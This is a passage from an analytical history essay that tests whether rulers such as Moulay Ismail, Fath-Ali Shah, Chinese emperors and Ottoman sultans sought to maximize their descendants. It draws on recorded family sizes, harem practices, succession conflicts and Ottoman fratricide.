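Moulay Ismail may not have chosen his own partners. His most senior wife allegedly controlled whom he slept with, according to Downey, who cites Einon. Nobody knows whether she favoured women who were likely to conceive. Einon estimated that if Ismail slept with women at random, avoiding only those who were menstruating, each had a 15.2 per cent chance of being at her most fertile. A man who wanted as many children as possible would have cared about improving those odds.

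In the simulation, having a set of favourites makes almost no difference to how many children the sultan has, but if he "falls in love" he has about a third fewer. Downey suspects that falling in love was not much of a problem for Moulay Ismail.

### The daughters

If Busnot was right that midwives killed the concubines' daughters, Moulay Ismail did not act like a ruler who wanted as many descendants as possible. Four wives could hardly have had more than a few dozen of the 571 daughters, so the midwives must have killed more than 500 girls. If half of them would have died young anyway and the other 250 had raised three children each, he would have had 750 more grandchildren, who would have carried as many copies of his genes as 375 more children.

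It is hard to find a genetic benefit that offsets this. A woman who loses a newborn can conceive again sooner, but the sultan already had hundreds of other women who could bear his children. He didn't need to save food for his sons, since the palace could feed several hundred more concubines than he needed. If he worried that sons-in-law would become rivals, he could have married his daughters to his slave soldiers.

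He may have believed that only sons continued his line, but he let his wives' daughters live, so the mother's rank evidently mattered to him. That is more consistent with caring about the standing of his house than with wanting as many descendants as possible.

The story may not be true. Saadat (2024), in *The offspring sex ratio at birth*, notes that *Guinness World Records* lists 525 sons and 342 daughters for the sultan by 1703, figures also credited to Busnot. If only the wives' daughters survived, each wife would have had about 85 daughters, so either the total includes girls who were killed at birth or most of the concubines' daughters lived.

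The two counts of sons are also hard to reconcile. To go from 525 sons in 1703 to 600 in 1704, he would have needed about 75 in a year, when his average was 19. At the usual sex ratio, 525 sons should have come with 500 daughters, so 158 daughters are missing from the *Guinness* figures. Midwives may have killed some of them, or the court may have been careless about counting girls. Busnot also called the sultan a bloodthirsty monster, and European writers exaggerated other stories about him, such as the number of Christian slaves he held. If the killings happened, they would be strong evidence against a wish for descendants, but the record is too poor for the argument to depend on them.

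### Walls, soldiers and a wound at fifty-five

Moulay Ismail's building works and wars are much better documented. He began a palace complex at Meknes in the year he became sultan and kept building for the rest of his reign, using at least 25,000 workers, most of them paid. About forty kilometres of walls surrounded the city, and one part of the complex linked some fifty palaces. He took marble from the Roman ruins at Volubilis and stripped an older palace in Marrakesh of its fittings. He liked to visit the building sites and sometimes had men executed for poor work.

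Some of this spending protected his family. He created the Black Guard during the wars for his throne because the tribal troops could change sides. A sultan who lost the throne would probably have lost his harem and many of his sons. But his last serious rival died in 1685, and the last of his rebel brothers fled into the Sahara in 1687. The army kept growing long after that. In 1694 he began a siege of the Spanish town of Ceuta that had not ended when he died 33 years later.

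In 1701, when he was about 55, Moulay Ismail personally led an invasion of Ottoman Algeria. The Algerians routed his army, wounded him and nearly captured him. He could have sent a general, as he often did, and stayed in Meknes, where he could still father dozens of children a year, but he chose to risk that for territory or glory.

His treatment of his sons is harder to interpret. Around 1700 he gave several of them provinces and troops, which put them in a good position to have large families but also let them fight each other. One son, Mohammed al-Alim, rebelled and seized Marrakesh. The sultan punished him by having a hand and an arm cut off, and he soon died. A son with an army is dangerous to his father and brothers, so Hamilton's rule might favour killing him. Another son, Zeydan, had put down that rebellion for his father. The sultan had Zeydan murdered in 1708 after learning that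 he had massacred the people of a captured town. The sultan had hundreds of sons left, so losing one would not have much effect on how many descendants he had. These killings are therefore better evidence of how he kept order than of whether he wanted grandchildren.

He did take nearly every opportunity to have children for decades, so unlike Augustus, he easily passes that test. But a strong sexual appetite would have had the same result, and it would also explain the extra women, which a wish for descendants does not.

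### Fath-Ali Shah's 260 children

The Persian record is better because court historians listed the members of the royal family. Two nineteenth-century historians, Khavari and Sepehr, report that Fath-Ali Shah had 260 children. Saadat interprets their histories to mean that 159 died before their father and 101 survived him, 55 sons and 46 daughters.

Sources disagree even about this record. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *FATḤ-ʿALĪ SHAH QĀJĀR* cites Sepehr for 60 surviving sons and 55 surviving daughters, a total of 115. *Persia and the Persian Question* (1892), by the British politician George Curzon, takes a total of 110 from the same history. Foreign visitors disagreed far more, and the estimates Curzon collected of the shah's children range from 105 to 600. One estimate, 159, is exactly the number of dead children in the Persian histories, so its author may have copied the wrong figure.

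The sources used by Saadat put the number of Fath-Ali Shah's wives at between 300 and 1,000, but Sepehr recorded only 157. Even with 157 wives, he averaged fewer than two children per wife, and with 1,000 he would have had about one child for every four wives.

Fath-Ali Shah had 260 children over 47 years of adult life, or between five and six a year. Using the same 18 months for each birth, eight or nine women would have been pregnant or nursing at a time, so a harem of a few dozen would have been enough. In the Barrett–Marshall version of the simulation, with ageing sperm and no ovulation detection, a man who has sex once a day would have 260 children in about 23 years. The shah took twice as long with several hundred women available. Some infants probably went unrecorded, and he may have spent much of his time with favourites who were already pregnant. Still, he doesn't seem to have used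 his harem to have as many children as he could.

The shah's wealth did little to keep his children alive. About 61 per cent died before he did, some of them as adults. Jakob Polak, an Austrian doctor who worked at the Persian court a generation later, reported that ordinary families lost about two-thirds of their children. The shah could not have done much about the diseases of the time, so the deaths are not a sign that he neglected his children.

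Saadat was mainly interested in the proportion of boys. The histories don't give the sex of every child, so he estimated it. Sepehr reports that 71.4 per cent of the dead children were male, which would make 168 sons and 92 daughters in all. Saadat also made a more cautious estimate, assuming that 60 per cent of the dead were male, which gives 150 sons and 110 daughters. Even then, chance would not easily explain the surplus of boys, since a difference at least this large would occur by luck about three times in a hundred (p = 0.031).

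He suggests two biological explanations. One is the Trivers–Willard hypothesis, which predicts that mothers with plenty of resources will tend to have sons, because a well-placed son can have more children than a well-placed daughter. The other is that high testosterone in the father makes boys more likely. Incomplete records are a simpler explanation. James Morier, a British diplomat who visited the court, counted 65 sons but could not learn how many daughters there were, because the court took no account of them. Most of the surplus of sons is among the children who had died, and a girl who died in infancy was the easiest child to leave out. If the historians recorded every son, the usual ratio of boys to girls implies that they left out between 33 and 68 girls.

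Saadat found no historical evidence that anyone killed newborn girls at this court. The shah's daughters grew up and married, so he does much better on this test than Moulay Ismail does in Busnot's account.

### Wives, princes and jewels

According to the Persian sources, the shah married some daughters of tribal chiefs and provincial lords to keep their families loyal. Encyclopaedia Iranica describes these wives as often being hostages for their families' good behaviour, and says he disliked many of those from the tribal nobility. Other wives were captives from the harems of dynasties his family had overthrown, and so were partly trophies. A former concubine of humble birth, Golbadan Baji, ran his private treasury with a staff of women accountants. The shah also divorced wives, demoted them and sold them to other men, so he was less possessive than Moulay Ismail.

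He seems to have enjoyed the women he chose for himself. He fell in love with a dancing girl named Tuti and mourned her for years after her early death. The histories describe a man who liked sex, music and company, and who had children as a result.

His sons are the strongest evidence for the reproductive view. The shah made them provincial governors, and they set up their own courts and harems. According to Curzon, several had 40 or 50 sons, and one rode out with a bodyguard of 60 of his sons. A Persian proverb held that camels, fleas and princes exist everywhere. Encyclopaedia Iranica puts the royal family at 1,000 people when the shah died in 1834 and at more than 10,000 by the middle of the century. No family grows that fast in about sixteen years, so the two figures must count different sets of relatives, but by any count he had an enormous number of descendants.

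The shah treated his sons much as a fitness maximizer would have, but he also had a political reason to do so. Early in his reign he depended on tribal chiefs he could not trust, and he replaced them with his sons. He also encouraged the princes to conquer land on the borders, partly to stop them fighting one another. He complained to a British envoy about the expense. "I have put a prince in every province," he said, and the provinces now sent him horses, shawls and pearls but hardly any money. He married his daughters to chiefs and officials to secure their loyalty, often for a high price. A ruler whose children were this useful would have had many of them whether or not he cared about descendants for their own sake.

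Fath-Ali Shah's only full brother, Hosaynqoli, rebelled in 1798 and demanded a share of the crown, then rebelled again in 1801. The shah pardoned him both times, the first time because their mother pleaded for him. They had also quarrelled over a woman, Maryam, whom the shah refused to give up. After their mother's death, the shah had Hosaynqoli blinded and then secretly executed, in 1803.

The execution of Hosaynqoli makes more sense as a way for the shah to stop worrying about him than as a way to spread the shah's genes. Removing a brother who had twice raised an army could well have helped the shah's genes, but by then Hosaynqoli was blind and living under the shah's control in a village near Tehran, with little prospect of taking the throne. He was in his twenties and could have had many more children, each carrying on average half as many copies of the shah's genes as one of the shah's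 own children.

The shah spent mostly on display. He sat for many portraits and sent some of them to London, Paris and St Petersburg. He had his image carved into cliffs beside the reliefs of ancient Persian kings, and his poet laureate wrote an epic of 70,000 verses about his deeds. He received ambassadors in clothes covered with enormous jewels, and once asked a minister to find out whether the visitors had admired his appearance. He also spent heavily on building and gilding shrines. The princes' upkeep was another major drain on the treasury, so some of his wealth did support his descendants, but he did not need so much display to father his 260 children.

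He was much less willing to pay for soldiers. Persia fought Russia from 1804 to 1813 and again from 1826, and lost its lands in the Caucasus. During the second war he would not pay to re-equip the army in Azerbaijan, which his heir, Abbas Mirza, commanded. When a Russian envoy brought him presents, he auctioned them off to Abbas Mirza. The Scottish traveller James Fraser thought that the shah's "ruling passion" was to accumulate wealth, and that it harmed his kingdom more than his enemies had. In the end he had to hand over much of his treasure to pay the Russians an indemnity of £4 million.

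Unlike Moulay Ismail, Fath-Ali Shah rarely led his troops in a major battle. A ruler who wanted more children would stay out of danger, but so would anyone who enjoyed palace life as much as he did. His hoarding is harder to reconcile with a wish for descendants, since he put his treasure ahead of the army that his heir's inheritance depended on.

None of Fath-Ali Shah's successors had a comparable family. Curzon, writing in the reign of his great-grandson Naser al-Din, observed that Naser al-Din came nowhere near him in wives or children. As shah, Naser al-Din could have filled his palace in the same way. He had a good reason not to, because the princes had by then become a heavy burden on the revenue, but a ruler who wanted descendants above everything else would have accepted the cost.

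## Chinese emperors and European kings

Moulay Ismail and Fath-Ali Shah are famous partly because of their huge families. Rulers who were recorded simply because they held office are a better guide to what most absolute rulers do, and China has the best sample of them. Emperors ruled there for more than two thousand years, and court historians listed their wives and children.

Li, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Why empresses have more sons?*, gathered these lists for 76 men from six dynasties: the Western Han, Eastern Han, Tang, Northern Song, Ming and Qing. They were testing whether high-ranking mothers have more boys, so they had no reason to pick out prolific fathers. On average, the men reigned for 19.4 years, had 10.9 recorded mates and fathered 14.25 recorded children, for a total of about 1,083 children. The number of children per man ranged from 0 to 65, with a standard deviation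 of 13.91.

The average of 14.25 children is slightly below the 15 or 16 that the most prolific hunter-gatherers had in Betzig's figures, and a few very large families pull it upward. Half of the 76 men had ten children or fewer, and only three had more than fifty.

Over the average reign, 14.25 children is about 0.7 a year. If Moulay Ismail really had 1,171 children in 32 years, he had about 37 a year, or about fifty times as many.

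| Ruler | Years of reign | Recorded mates | Recorded children | Children per year of reign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huizong (Northern Song) | 26 | 36 | 65 | 2.5 |
| Xuanzong (Tang) | 45 | 38 | 59 | 1.3 |
| Kangxi (Qing) | 62 | 66 | 56 | 0.9 |
| Yongle (Ming) | 23 | 21 | 9 | 0.4 |
| Jiajing (Ming) | 46 | 92 | 13 | 0.3 |
| Hongzhi (Ming) | 19 | 1 | 5 | 0.3 |
| Wu (Western Han) | 55 | 10 | 12 | 0.2 |
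| Average of all 76 | 19.4 | 10.9 | 14.25 | 0.7 |
| Moulay Ismail, from Busnot's report | 32 | 504 | 1,171 | 37 |

If each birth makes a woman unavailable for 18 months, as in the simulation of Moulay Ismail's harem, the average emperor had about one woman pregnant or nursing at any time. Two healthy wives could have given him all his recorded children. Even 0.7 children a year overstates how much emperors used their power to have children, because they came to the throne at 24 on average and many were already fathers by then.

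The way Li and colleagues chose their emperors probably inflates the average a little. They used only dynasties that lasted more than a century, and a family short of heirs was less likely to last that long. They also required each emperor to have ruled for more than a year, to be over fourteen and to be able to have children, and this last rule may have removed some childless men. They did not apply the rules strictly, since the 76 include two men who never reigned, the fathers of the first Han and Qing rulers, and eight men with no recorded children, five of whom died as boys or young men, none older than about 22.

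But the court's lists are incomplete. Li and colleagues found the number of concubines for only 54 of the 76 men, and a palace maid who never had a child could easily go unrecorded. The historian Kenneth Swope, quoted in Atlas Obscura's *This Chinese Emperor Swore Off Consorts*, estimates that emperors slept with a few dozen women on average. Historians must also have missed children, especially girls and infants who died. For the Western Han they recorded 55 sons and only 18 daughters, so they probably left out more than thirty girls. They did much better for the Tang, recording 200 sons and 191 daughters.

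Even if the historians recorded only half of the children, the average emperor would have had about 1.5 a year, a twenty-fifth of the rate claimed for Moulay Ismail.

### Polygamy as a duty

Duty was part of the reason these men had even that many children. McMahon (2013), in *The Institution of Polygamy in the Chinese Imperial Palace*, argues that official doctrine obliged an emperor to take concubines, because he owed it to his ancestors to continue the male line and the approved method was to have many sons by many women. The court ranked the women, from a single empress down to many junior consorts, and expected him to divide his attention among them.

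An ancient ritual text put the ideal number of wives at 121. Wang Mang, who seized the throne from the Han in AD 9, had made a show of living with only one wife. After she and his sons died, an adviser urged him to follow the ancient model, and he took a new empress and 120 other women.

Officials complained when an emperor neglected this side of his work. The Chenghua emperor, who ruled from 1464 to 1487, spent too much time with Lady Wan, who had been his nursemaid. His advisers reminded him that having sons "depends on there being many mothers". Empresses could apply the same pressure. The wife of Emperor Ming of the Eastern Han often worried that he was not seeking children from enough women, and she picked out candidates herself.

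Several emperors chose to devote themselves to one woman, which a man who wanted as many descendants as possible would not have done. Xuanzong fell in love with Yang Guifei, originally the wife of one of his sons, and stayed with her for years, though she bore him no recorded children. The Shunzhi emperor of the Qing tried to depose his empress in favour of a consort called Dong'e, and sank into a deep depression when she died. Officials regarded such attachments as a serious fault, partly because they distracted an emperor from government. They probably also reduced the number of his children. In the simulation of Moulay Ismail's harem, falling in love reduced the number of children the sultan had by about a third.

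McMahon also suggests, more cynically, that the institution may have given formal approval to a powerful man's wish for many sexual partners, which would have been too brazen to state openly. The founders of the Han, Ming and Qing all took wives and concubines from enemies they had defeated, and none of them needed a ritual text as a reason. But if the duty was partly an excuse for sex and for showing off a victory, that gives us no extra reason to think that emperors wanted children for their own sake.

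Emperors took some consorts for reasons that had little to do with sex or sons. Emperor Wu of the Jin, who ruled in the third century and reportedly had ten thousand women in his palace, took the poet Zuo Fen as a consort. People called her ugly and he never made her a favourite, but he liked to hear her talk about literature.

An emperor's power inside the palace also had limits. Yang Jian, the founder of the Sui dynasty, swore to his empress that he would have children by no other woman. When he made a concubine pregnant, the empress had her killed. He rode out of the palace in a fury, and when his attendants caught up with him, he sighed that he was an emperor and still could not do as he pleased. He evidently did not want to punish or replace the empress. After she died, he became infatuated with two consorts and fell ill, and he said on his deathbed that this would not have happened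 if she had lived.

### The emperor with one wife

The Hongzhi emperor, Chenghua's son, ruled from 1487 to 1505 and is the clearest example of a Chinese ruler who passed up easy chances to reproduce. According to Atlas Obscura, he had two sons and three daughters, all by his empress, and apparently slept with nobody else. Li and colleagues say two of the daughters were born to concubines, but they also list him as having no concubines, so the claim about the daughters is probably a mistake.

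Hongzhi had good reason to fear harems. Lady Wan had murdered as many of his father's babies as she could find, and often their mothers too. A eunuch hid him from her for his first five years. Once his father named him heir, she could no longer safely kill him, so she killed his mother. The historian Sarah Schneewind suggests that he settled on one woman because he wanted his wife and babies to live.

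The risk of murder in the harem could make it harder to have many descendants than it looks, but not hard enough to explain Hongzhi's choice if he wanted descendants above all. Chenghua had 19 recorded children in spite of Lady Wan, almost four times as many as Hongzhi. Murders also didn't happen in every harem. Two centuries later, the Kangxi emperor had 56 children by thirty women, and McMahon finds no sign of ugly conflicts among them.

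Schneewind also points to Confucian respect for fidelity and to Hongzhi's campaign against corruption, for which he wanted to set a good example. Doctors of the time believed that too much sex drained a man's energy. We don't know which of these mattered most to him, but in each case he was giving up likely children for a quiet household, a good name or his health.

Hongzhi's restraint contributed to the end of his male line. He died at 35, and when his son, the Zhengde emperor, died childless in 1521, the throne went to a cousin.

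### Stolen wives, elixirs and campaigns

Zhengde behaved very differently from his father. He kidnapped other men's wives, and one writer claimed that he rode up to rich people's houses at night and stole the women. In 1516 he took up with a Lady Ma, who was married and pregnant. McMahon adds that he reportedly liked handsome young eunuchs. Historians despised him, so some of these stories may be exaggerated. Infertility could explain why he had no children, but not why he chose a woman who was already pregnant by another man and could not conceive his child for many months.

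His cousin and successor, the Jiajing emperor, had more recorded mates than any other man in the sample. After ten years on the throne he still had no children, and Sinica Podcast's *This Week in China's History* describes the resulting worry about the succession. Jiajing consulted experts on sex and took aphrodisiacs. His first son was born in 1533, and two more followed within six months.

Once he had heirs, Jiajing became preoccupied with living for ever. If he had mainly needed heirs, he could have relaxed, and if he had wanted descendants, he would have concentrated on having more. A Daoist adviser persuaded him that he could absorb vital essence from virgins, so he had hundreds of girls brought into the palace. His drugs, which contained lead and arsenic, gave him stomach and skin disorders and fits of rage. A group of his palace women hated him enough to try to strangle him.

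A longer life could in principle have meant more children, but he had only 13 by 92 women, or one for every seven. That is 0.28 children per year of reign, compared with 0.26 for Hongzhi, who had one wife. His case shows how few children a large harem can add when its owner wants something else from it.

The Yongle emperor devoted himself to conquest and building. He took the throne from his nephew in a civil war when he was in his early forties, moved the capital to Beijing and built the Forbidden City. He had nine recorded children. Five were by his empress, and according to Li and colleagues she had them all before she became empress. His twenty concubines had the other four. At about fifty he began to lead campaigns into Mongolia in person, and he died at 64 on the way home from the fifth. Some of these campaigns may have made the dynasty safer for his sons, but he could have sent generals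 to lead some of them and stayed at the palace with his concubines.

An emperor's expensive hobbies did not always mean he had fewer children. Huizong was a gifted painter and calligrapher who collected thousands of paintings and built an enormous garden in his capital. He also had 65 children, more than anyone else in the sample. Fathering a child took an emperor very little time, and other people in the palace raised the children. But in 1127 an army of the Jurchen, a people from the northeast, took the capital and carried off Huizong and most of his family. A ruler who put his descendants first would have worried more about his frontier than about his garden, though historians disagree about how far Huizong's tastes were to blame for the defeat.

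Kangxi had the steadiest record, with at least one child born in every year but two between 1667 and 1690. The most he had in one year was five, in 1683. At least 24 of his consorts had no children.

### How officials got their extra sons

Chinese men other than emperors also had more children if they ranked higher. Hu (2020), in *Survival of the Confucians*, used the genealogies of six lineages in southeastern China, which cover 35,691 men between 1400 and 1900. She sorted the men into seven ranks and counted how many sons each had who survived infancy. A man in the top rank could expect three times as many as a commoner.

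He could also expect 77 per cent more marriages, because rank brought wealth, and a man needed wealth to remarry or take a concubine. After Hu adjusted for the number of marriages, men in the top three ranks had no more sons than commoners, though two of the lower ranks kept an advantage of about 15 per cent. *Survival of the literati* (Hu 2023), the published version of the study, covers 36,456 men. It puts the advantage of men with degrees or offices at more than double and finds that their children were also less likely to die young.

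So higher-status men had more sons largely because they had more wives, but they may have wanted those wives for different reasons. Some must have married again because they had no son. Ming law allowed a man to take a secondary wife if he had no son by forty, and a man who did so to get an heir would have had no reason to continue once he had one or two. Others wanted a concubine and could afford one. Hu's figures are consistent with either motive.

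### Kings with one wife at a time

European kings could not add wives in this way. In *The Rise of the Stationary Bandit*, the political scientist Yuhua Wang describes how the Church campaigned against polygyny, concubinage, divorce, remarriage and adoption. The Church had a financial interest as well as a religious one, since families without heirs were more likely to leave it their property. As a result, a barren marriage could end a king's line.

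In Wang's own data on rulers from 221 BC to 1911, Chinese emperors had on average 7.57 spouses, 6.97 sons and 3.12 daughters. That ratio of sons to daughters is biologically implausible, so here too the sources must have left out many girls. With a normal number of daughters, the average would be 13 to 14 children, close to Li and colleagues' figure. More than 80 per cent of the emperors had at least one son, whereas many European kings died without a surviving son.

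The Church's rules kept kings to one wife at a time, but McMahon notes that Christian rulers, and even some popes, still had mistresses. Women at the French court competed to become the king's mistress because the position brought wealth and privilege. Louis XIV was open about his relationship with Madame de Montespan but secretive about others. The court brought up royal bastards in secret, though some of the sons later received important posts.

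A king who wanted descendants could therefore have had dozens and given them land and titles, but he could not easily have made them his heirs. This makes European kings a good test of whether rulers wanted descendants or heirs.

Henry VIII wanted an heir. He had an illegitimate son, whom he made a duke, but he broke with Rome to end his first marriage and married six times in pursuit of a legitimate son. After 38 years on the throne, he left three legitimate children, none of whom had children. If he had wanted descendants instead, he had the power to ignore legitimacy and could have kept many mistresses.

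Charles II did roughly that. His wife had no surviving children and he refused to divorce her, but he acknowledged at least a dozen children by his mistresses and gave titles to many of them. He did well in evolutionary terms, and several English dukes still descend from him. But he also enjoyed his mistresses' company, which is enough to explain why he had so many children. Many politicians wanted his eldest illegitimate son to replace his brother James as heir, but Charles refused. After James became king, that son rebelled and James had him beheaded.

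It is hard to say how common such families were. Wang cites a calculation that eleven of the eighteen kings who ruled England between 1485 and 1952 had no sons, legitimate or illegitimate. That cannot be literally true, because at least ten of the eighteen had legitimate sons. It probably means that eleven had no illegitimate sons. If so, most of these kings either did not take the opportunity to have children outside marriage or hid the ones they had.

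### Sons as a way to stay on the throne

A ruler might also want sons because powerful subjects are more likely to stay loyal if they expect someone to reward them after he dies, and an obvious heir gives them that expectation. But an heir is also a danger, because he has the means and the motive to take the throne early. Wang describes a study in which Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell examined 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. Fewer of them lost their thrones in states where the eldest son inherited. Kokkonen and Sundell attribute this to the eldest son usually being young enough to wait.

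In *Sons and Lovers*, a study of more than 1,000 Chinese and European monarchs over the same eight centuries, Wang found that rulers with more male heirs were less likely to lose the throne. Chinese emperors could also choose among their sons, and only 44.62 per cent of those who passed the throne down within the family left it to the first-born.

Part of this link may run in the other direction, since a king overthrown after two years has had little time to father sons. In Wang's data, Chinese emperors had many more heirs than European kings but were no safer overall, so the advantage of having more heirs can't have been very large, or something else must have offset it. In both places the chance of losing the throne was around 30 per cent or somewhat lower in the eighteenth century, while for Islamic rulers it was almost 60 per cent.

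*A Quantitative History of Regicide in China* (Chen and Lin 2026) gives a less optimistic account of Chinese rulers. Of 1,948 rulers of 448 states, including many small and short-lived ones, 35.7 per cent died unnaturally. That is about three such deaths for every hundred years of rule, generally higher than the European rate. Peasant rebels committed only 1.4 per cent of the killings, and relatives, ministers and invading armies committed the rest. Like Wang, Chen and Lin find that rulers who named a successor were less likely to die unnaturally.

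An emperor who understood his position would therefore have wanted sons even if he had no interest in descendants, but he would not have needed many. If each son has an even chance of outliving his father, seven sons give a better than 99 per cent chance that at least one will. Seven is also the average in Wang's data. This may be a coincidence, but it means the typical emperor had about as many sons as a cautious politician would have chosen to have.

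Beyond that number, more sons mostly meant more rivals. Gaozu, the first Tang emperor, had 22 sons by Li and colleagues' count. In 626 one of them, Li Shimin, killed two of his brothers. The China Project's *In the 7th century, a Chinese coup of Shakespearean proportions* describes how Gaozu, with Li Shimin's army at the palace gates, named him heir and abdicated two months later. Kangxi had 36 recorded sons. He twice removed the son he had chosen as heir, and he spent his last years watching his sons fight over the succession.

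## Ottoman sultans, who limited their families and killed their brothers

The Ottoman family ruled an empire that began in north-western Anatolia around 1300 and lasted until 1922. No church stopped its sultans from keeping concubines, and at its peak their harem held more than two thousand women. Yet the sultans averaged only fourteen children each (Alderson, 1956, *The Structure of the Ottoman Dynasty*), almost the same as the Chinese emperors. Three sultans had more than forty children and four had none.

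The historian Leslie Peirce writes in *Myth and Reality of the Ottoman Harem* that under all but one or two sultans, few women in the harem ever slept with the ruler. The sultan's mother ran the harem, most of its women were servants or administrators, and Peirce compares it to a nunnery. The harem could hold two thousand women, but *Presenting the Imperial Family* (Brookes, 2023) describes a system of up to four consorts and usually no more than four concubines of the next rank, each with her own apartment and servants.

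Alderson's family trees give the following numbers. Some births must be missing, especially those of daughters, and a few unnamed children may be duplicates of named ones.

| Sultan | Reign | Recorded sons | Recorded daughters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayezid II | 1481–1512 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Süleyman I | 1520–1566 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Murad III | 1574–1595 | 24 | 32 | 56 |
| Ahmed I | 1603–1617 | 12 | 9 | 21 |
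| Murad IV | 1623–1640 | 5 | 12 | 17 |
| Ibrahim | 1640–1648 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Süleyman II | 1687–1691 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Alderson says the early sultans had smaller families because they usually kept to one or two women and spent much of their time at war, without the harem. That may be part of the reason, but Süleyman I reigned for 46 years and had eleven children, which is very few even for a man who was often away.

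### One son for each mother

Historians also describe a custom, well established by the later fifteenth century, that the sultan stopped sleeping with a concubine once she had given him a son. She might already have daughters, but she would not have a second son. Alderson lists eight sons and eight consorts for Bayezid II, which fits this pattern, although one historian thought two of the sons had the same mother.

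The custom probably arose from the way the Ottomans chose a sultan. Every son had an equal claim, whatever his age. Each went to govern a province in his teens or earlier, and Ekinci, in *Fratricide in Ottoman Law*, notes that the prince's mother usually went with him. When the sultan died, the sons raced to the capital, and the winner could be expected to kill the others. A mother would do everything she could to help her only son win, but if she had two, she could live with only one of them, and one would probably kill the other.

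The custom limited how many sons each woman had, but it did not have to reduce the sultan's total number of children, because he could replace her with any of several hundred other women. A ruler who wanted as many descendants as possible could have obeyed the custom and still had a hundred sons. The sultans' small families therefore show that they had fewer children than they could have had with the women available to them.

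Süleyman I ignored the custom. He married a concubine named Hürrem, known in Europe as Roxelana, and had five sons and a daughter with her. Bookforum's *Bend the Knee*, a review of Peirce's biography of Hürrem, says she "shattered tradition" by creating a nuclear family. Two of her sons, Selim and Bayezid, fought over the succession while their father was still alive. Bayezid lost and fled to Persia, but the shah sold him back, and by the end of 1561 he and five of his sons had been killed on Süleyman's orders. Süleyman had already executed Mustafa, his son by another woman, along with Mustafa's son. Ekinci writes that there was little evidence Mustafa had planned to revolt. Of Süleyman's eight sons, only Selim outlived him.

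### The law of fratricide

Süleyman's great-grandfather Mehmed II, who conquered Constantinople in 1453, had made it legal for a sultan to kill his brothers. His law code allows whichever of his sons becomes sultan to do so for the good order of the world, and adds that most religious scholars permit it. The surviving copies date from the seventeenth century, and some modern scholars have called the clause a forgery, but Ekinci considers its authenticity settled.

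Sultans had killed their brothers before this, and Mehmed's family had good reason to fear leaving brothers alive. After the conqueror Timur defeated and captured Bayezid I in 1402, Bayezid's sons fought each other for eleven years and nearly destroyed the state. But Mehmed's first victim, in 1451, was his infant half-brother. History Today's *Heads Will Roll* describes how Mehmed sent a man to strangle the baby in the bath while he visited the women of the harem to hear their condolences on his father's death. According to Alderson, the court was so shocked that Mehmed blamed the killer and had him executed.

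The baby could still be dangerous, because Islamic law allowed a child to reign with a regent and his mother came from the ruling family of a neighbouring state. Those were reasons to keep him under guard, but Mehmed did not need to kill him yet, because it would be many years before the boy could lead an army.

Ekinci's *The History of Fratricide in the Ottoman Empire* puts the number of executed princes at 60. Sixteen of them had revolted and seven had tried to, so the other 37 were killed as a precaution. The fratricide law did not apply to women, because they could not inherit the throne or pass on a claim to it.

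### Murad III's late family

Murad III had his five brothers killed when he became sultan in 1574. The dynasty then depended on his own sons, and he had few. A contemporary named Salamone, whom Alderson quotes, wrote that Murad had been with a concubine called Safiye for thirty-two years when he died, and had no other partner for twenty of them. His mother, Nurbanu, and one of his sisters urged him to take more women. The public also complained that the empire's hopes rested on a single son. Murad eventually gave in and took so many women that nobody was sure of the number, though many said it was more than fifty.

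Nurbanu may have been acting partly out of self-interest, since she and Safiye were rivals for influence. But several of Safiye's children had died in infancy, so there was reason to worry about heirs.

The dates of birth support the story. Alderson gives dates for ten of Murad's 24 sons, and eight of those were born between 1582 and 1587, when Murad was in his late thirties or about forty. People said he had 102 or 104 children, but Alderson thinks this is much too high. The chroniclers recorded 46, and Alderson could find only 56 even on a generous count. If about fifty of these were born in the last thirteen years of his life, he had almost four a year. That is a higher rate than Huizong's, the Chinese emperor with the largest recorded family, but only about a tenth of the rate Busnot reported for Moulay Ismail.

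Murad had passed up easy chances to have children for most of two decades. His relatives, who wanted heirs, had to talk him into having more. Half a dozen healthy boys would have satisfied them. He kept having children long after he had that many, so by then he was probably doing it because he enjoyed the women's company.

None of the sons born in this late burst gave Murad a grandchild. He died in January 1595, and his eldest son, Mehmed III, hurried to the capital from his province. On 28 January, Mehmed had his nineteen surviving brothers strangled. Murad's only surviving children were then Mehmed, who was born in 1566, before Murad's family intervened, and his daughters. Seventeen of the daughters reportedly died of plague in 1598.

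### What nineteen half-brothers were worth

Almost all of the nineteen were sons of Murad's later concubines, so they were Mehmed's half-brothers, and each child they would have had counts for a quarter of one of his own. If each victim would have raised k children, killing all nineteen cost Mehmed the equivalent of

19 × k/4 = 4.75k

children of his own. If k is 3, the cost is 14.25 children, or about as many as an average sultan had in his whole life.

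(One victim, Selim, has a recorded birth date of 1567, when Safiye was supposedly Murad's only partner. That would make him a full brother and raise the total to 5k, or 15 children. But if Murad had had two healthy sons all that time, nobody would have complained that he had only one, so the date is probably wrong.)

A reasonable guess is that Mehmed's brothers would have had three children each. Four of Süleyman's sons grew up but never reigned. In Alderson's tables they had eleven children, three, one and none, an average of just under four. Two of these men died at about 22 and Süleyman killed the other two in their thirties, so they would have had more had they lived longer. But many of Mehmed's brothers were still boys in 1595, and some would have died of disease before they could marry.

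Sparing his brothers would also have been dangerous for Mehmed. Ogier Ghiselin de Busbecq, an Austrian ambassador in Süleyman's time, observed that soldiers never stopped making demands on a sultan who had a living brother, because they could threaten to put the brother on the throne. A brother who took power would probably have killed Mehmed and his sons.

Suppose that Mehmed expected to have fourteen children in all, and that a successful rival would have killed every one of them. The death of one half-brother is equivalent to losing three-quarters of a child. Killing him therefore benefits Mehmed only if it reduces the chance of losing all fourteen children by more than about 5 percentage points (0.75 divided by 14). A grown prince with his own troops could easily be that dangerous, but an eight-year-old boy in the palace might not be. Killing all nineteen would benefit Mehmed only if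 the brothers were almost certain to destroy his whole family if he spared them. Even this calculation overstates the danger, since a rival would normally have let Mehmed's daughters live.

But this calculation assumes that the nineteen brothers would have raised families in peace, which they would not have done under Ottoman rules. Ekinci argues that princes who escaped execution would have killed their rivals instead. If one of the brothers had won, he would probably have killed the other eighteen as well as Mehmed. The only nephews and nieces Mehmed could have expected would then have been the winner's children. Fourteen of them would be genetically equivalent to three and a half of his own children, far fewer than the fourteen he could have by killing first. As long as every prince expected the others to kill, a sultan could easily gain more genetically by killing his brothers than he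 lost.

Killing only some of the brothers also did little good. Soldiers who wanted a different sultan needed just one prince, so a single survivor was almost as dangerous as nineteen. This helps to explain why Mehmed killed the youngest boys too.

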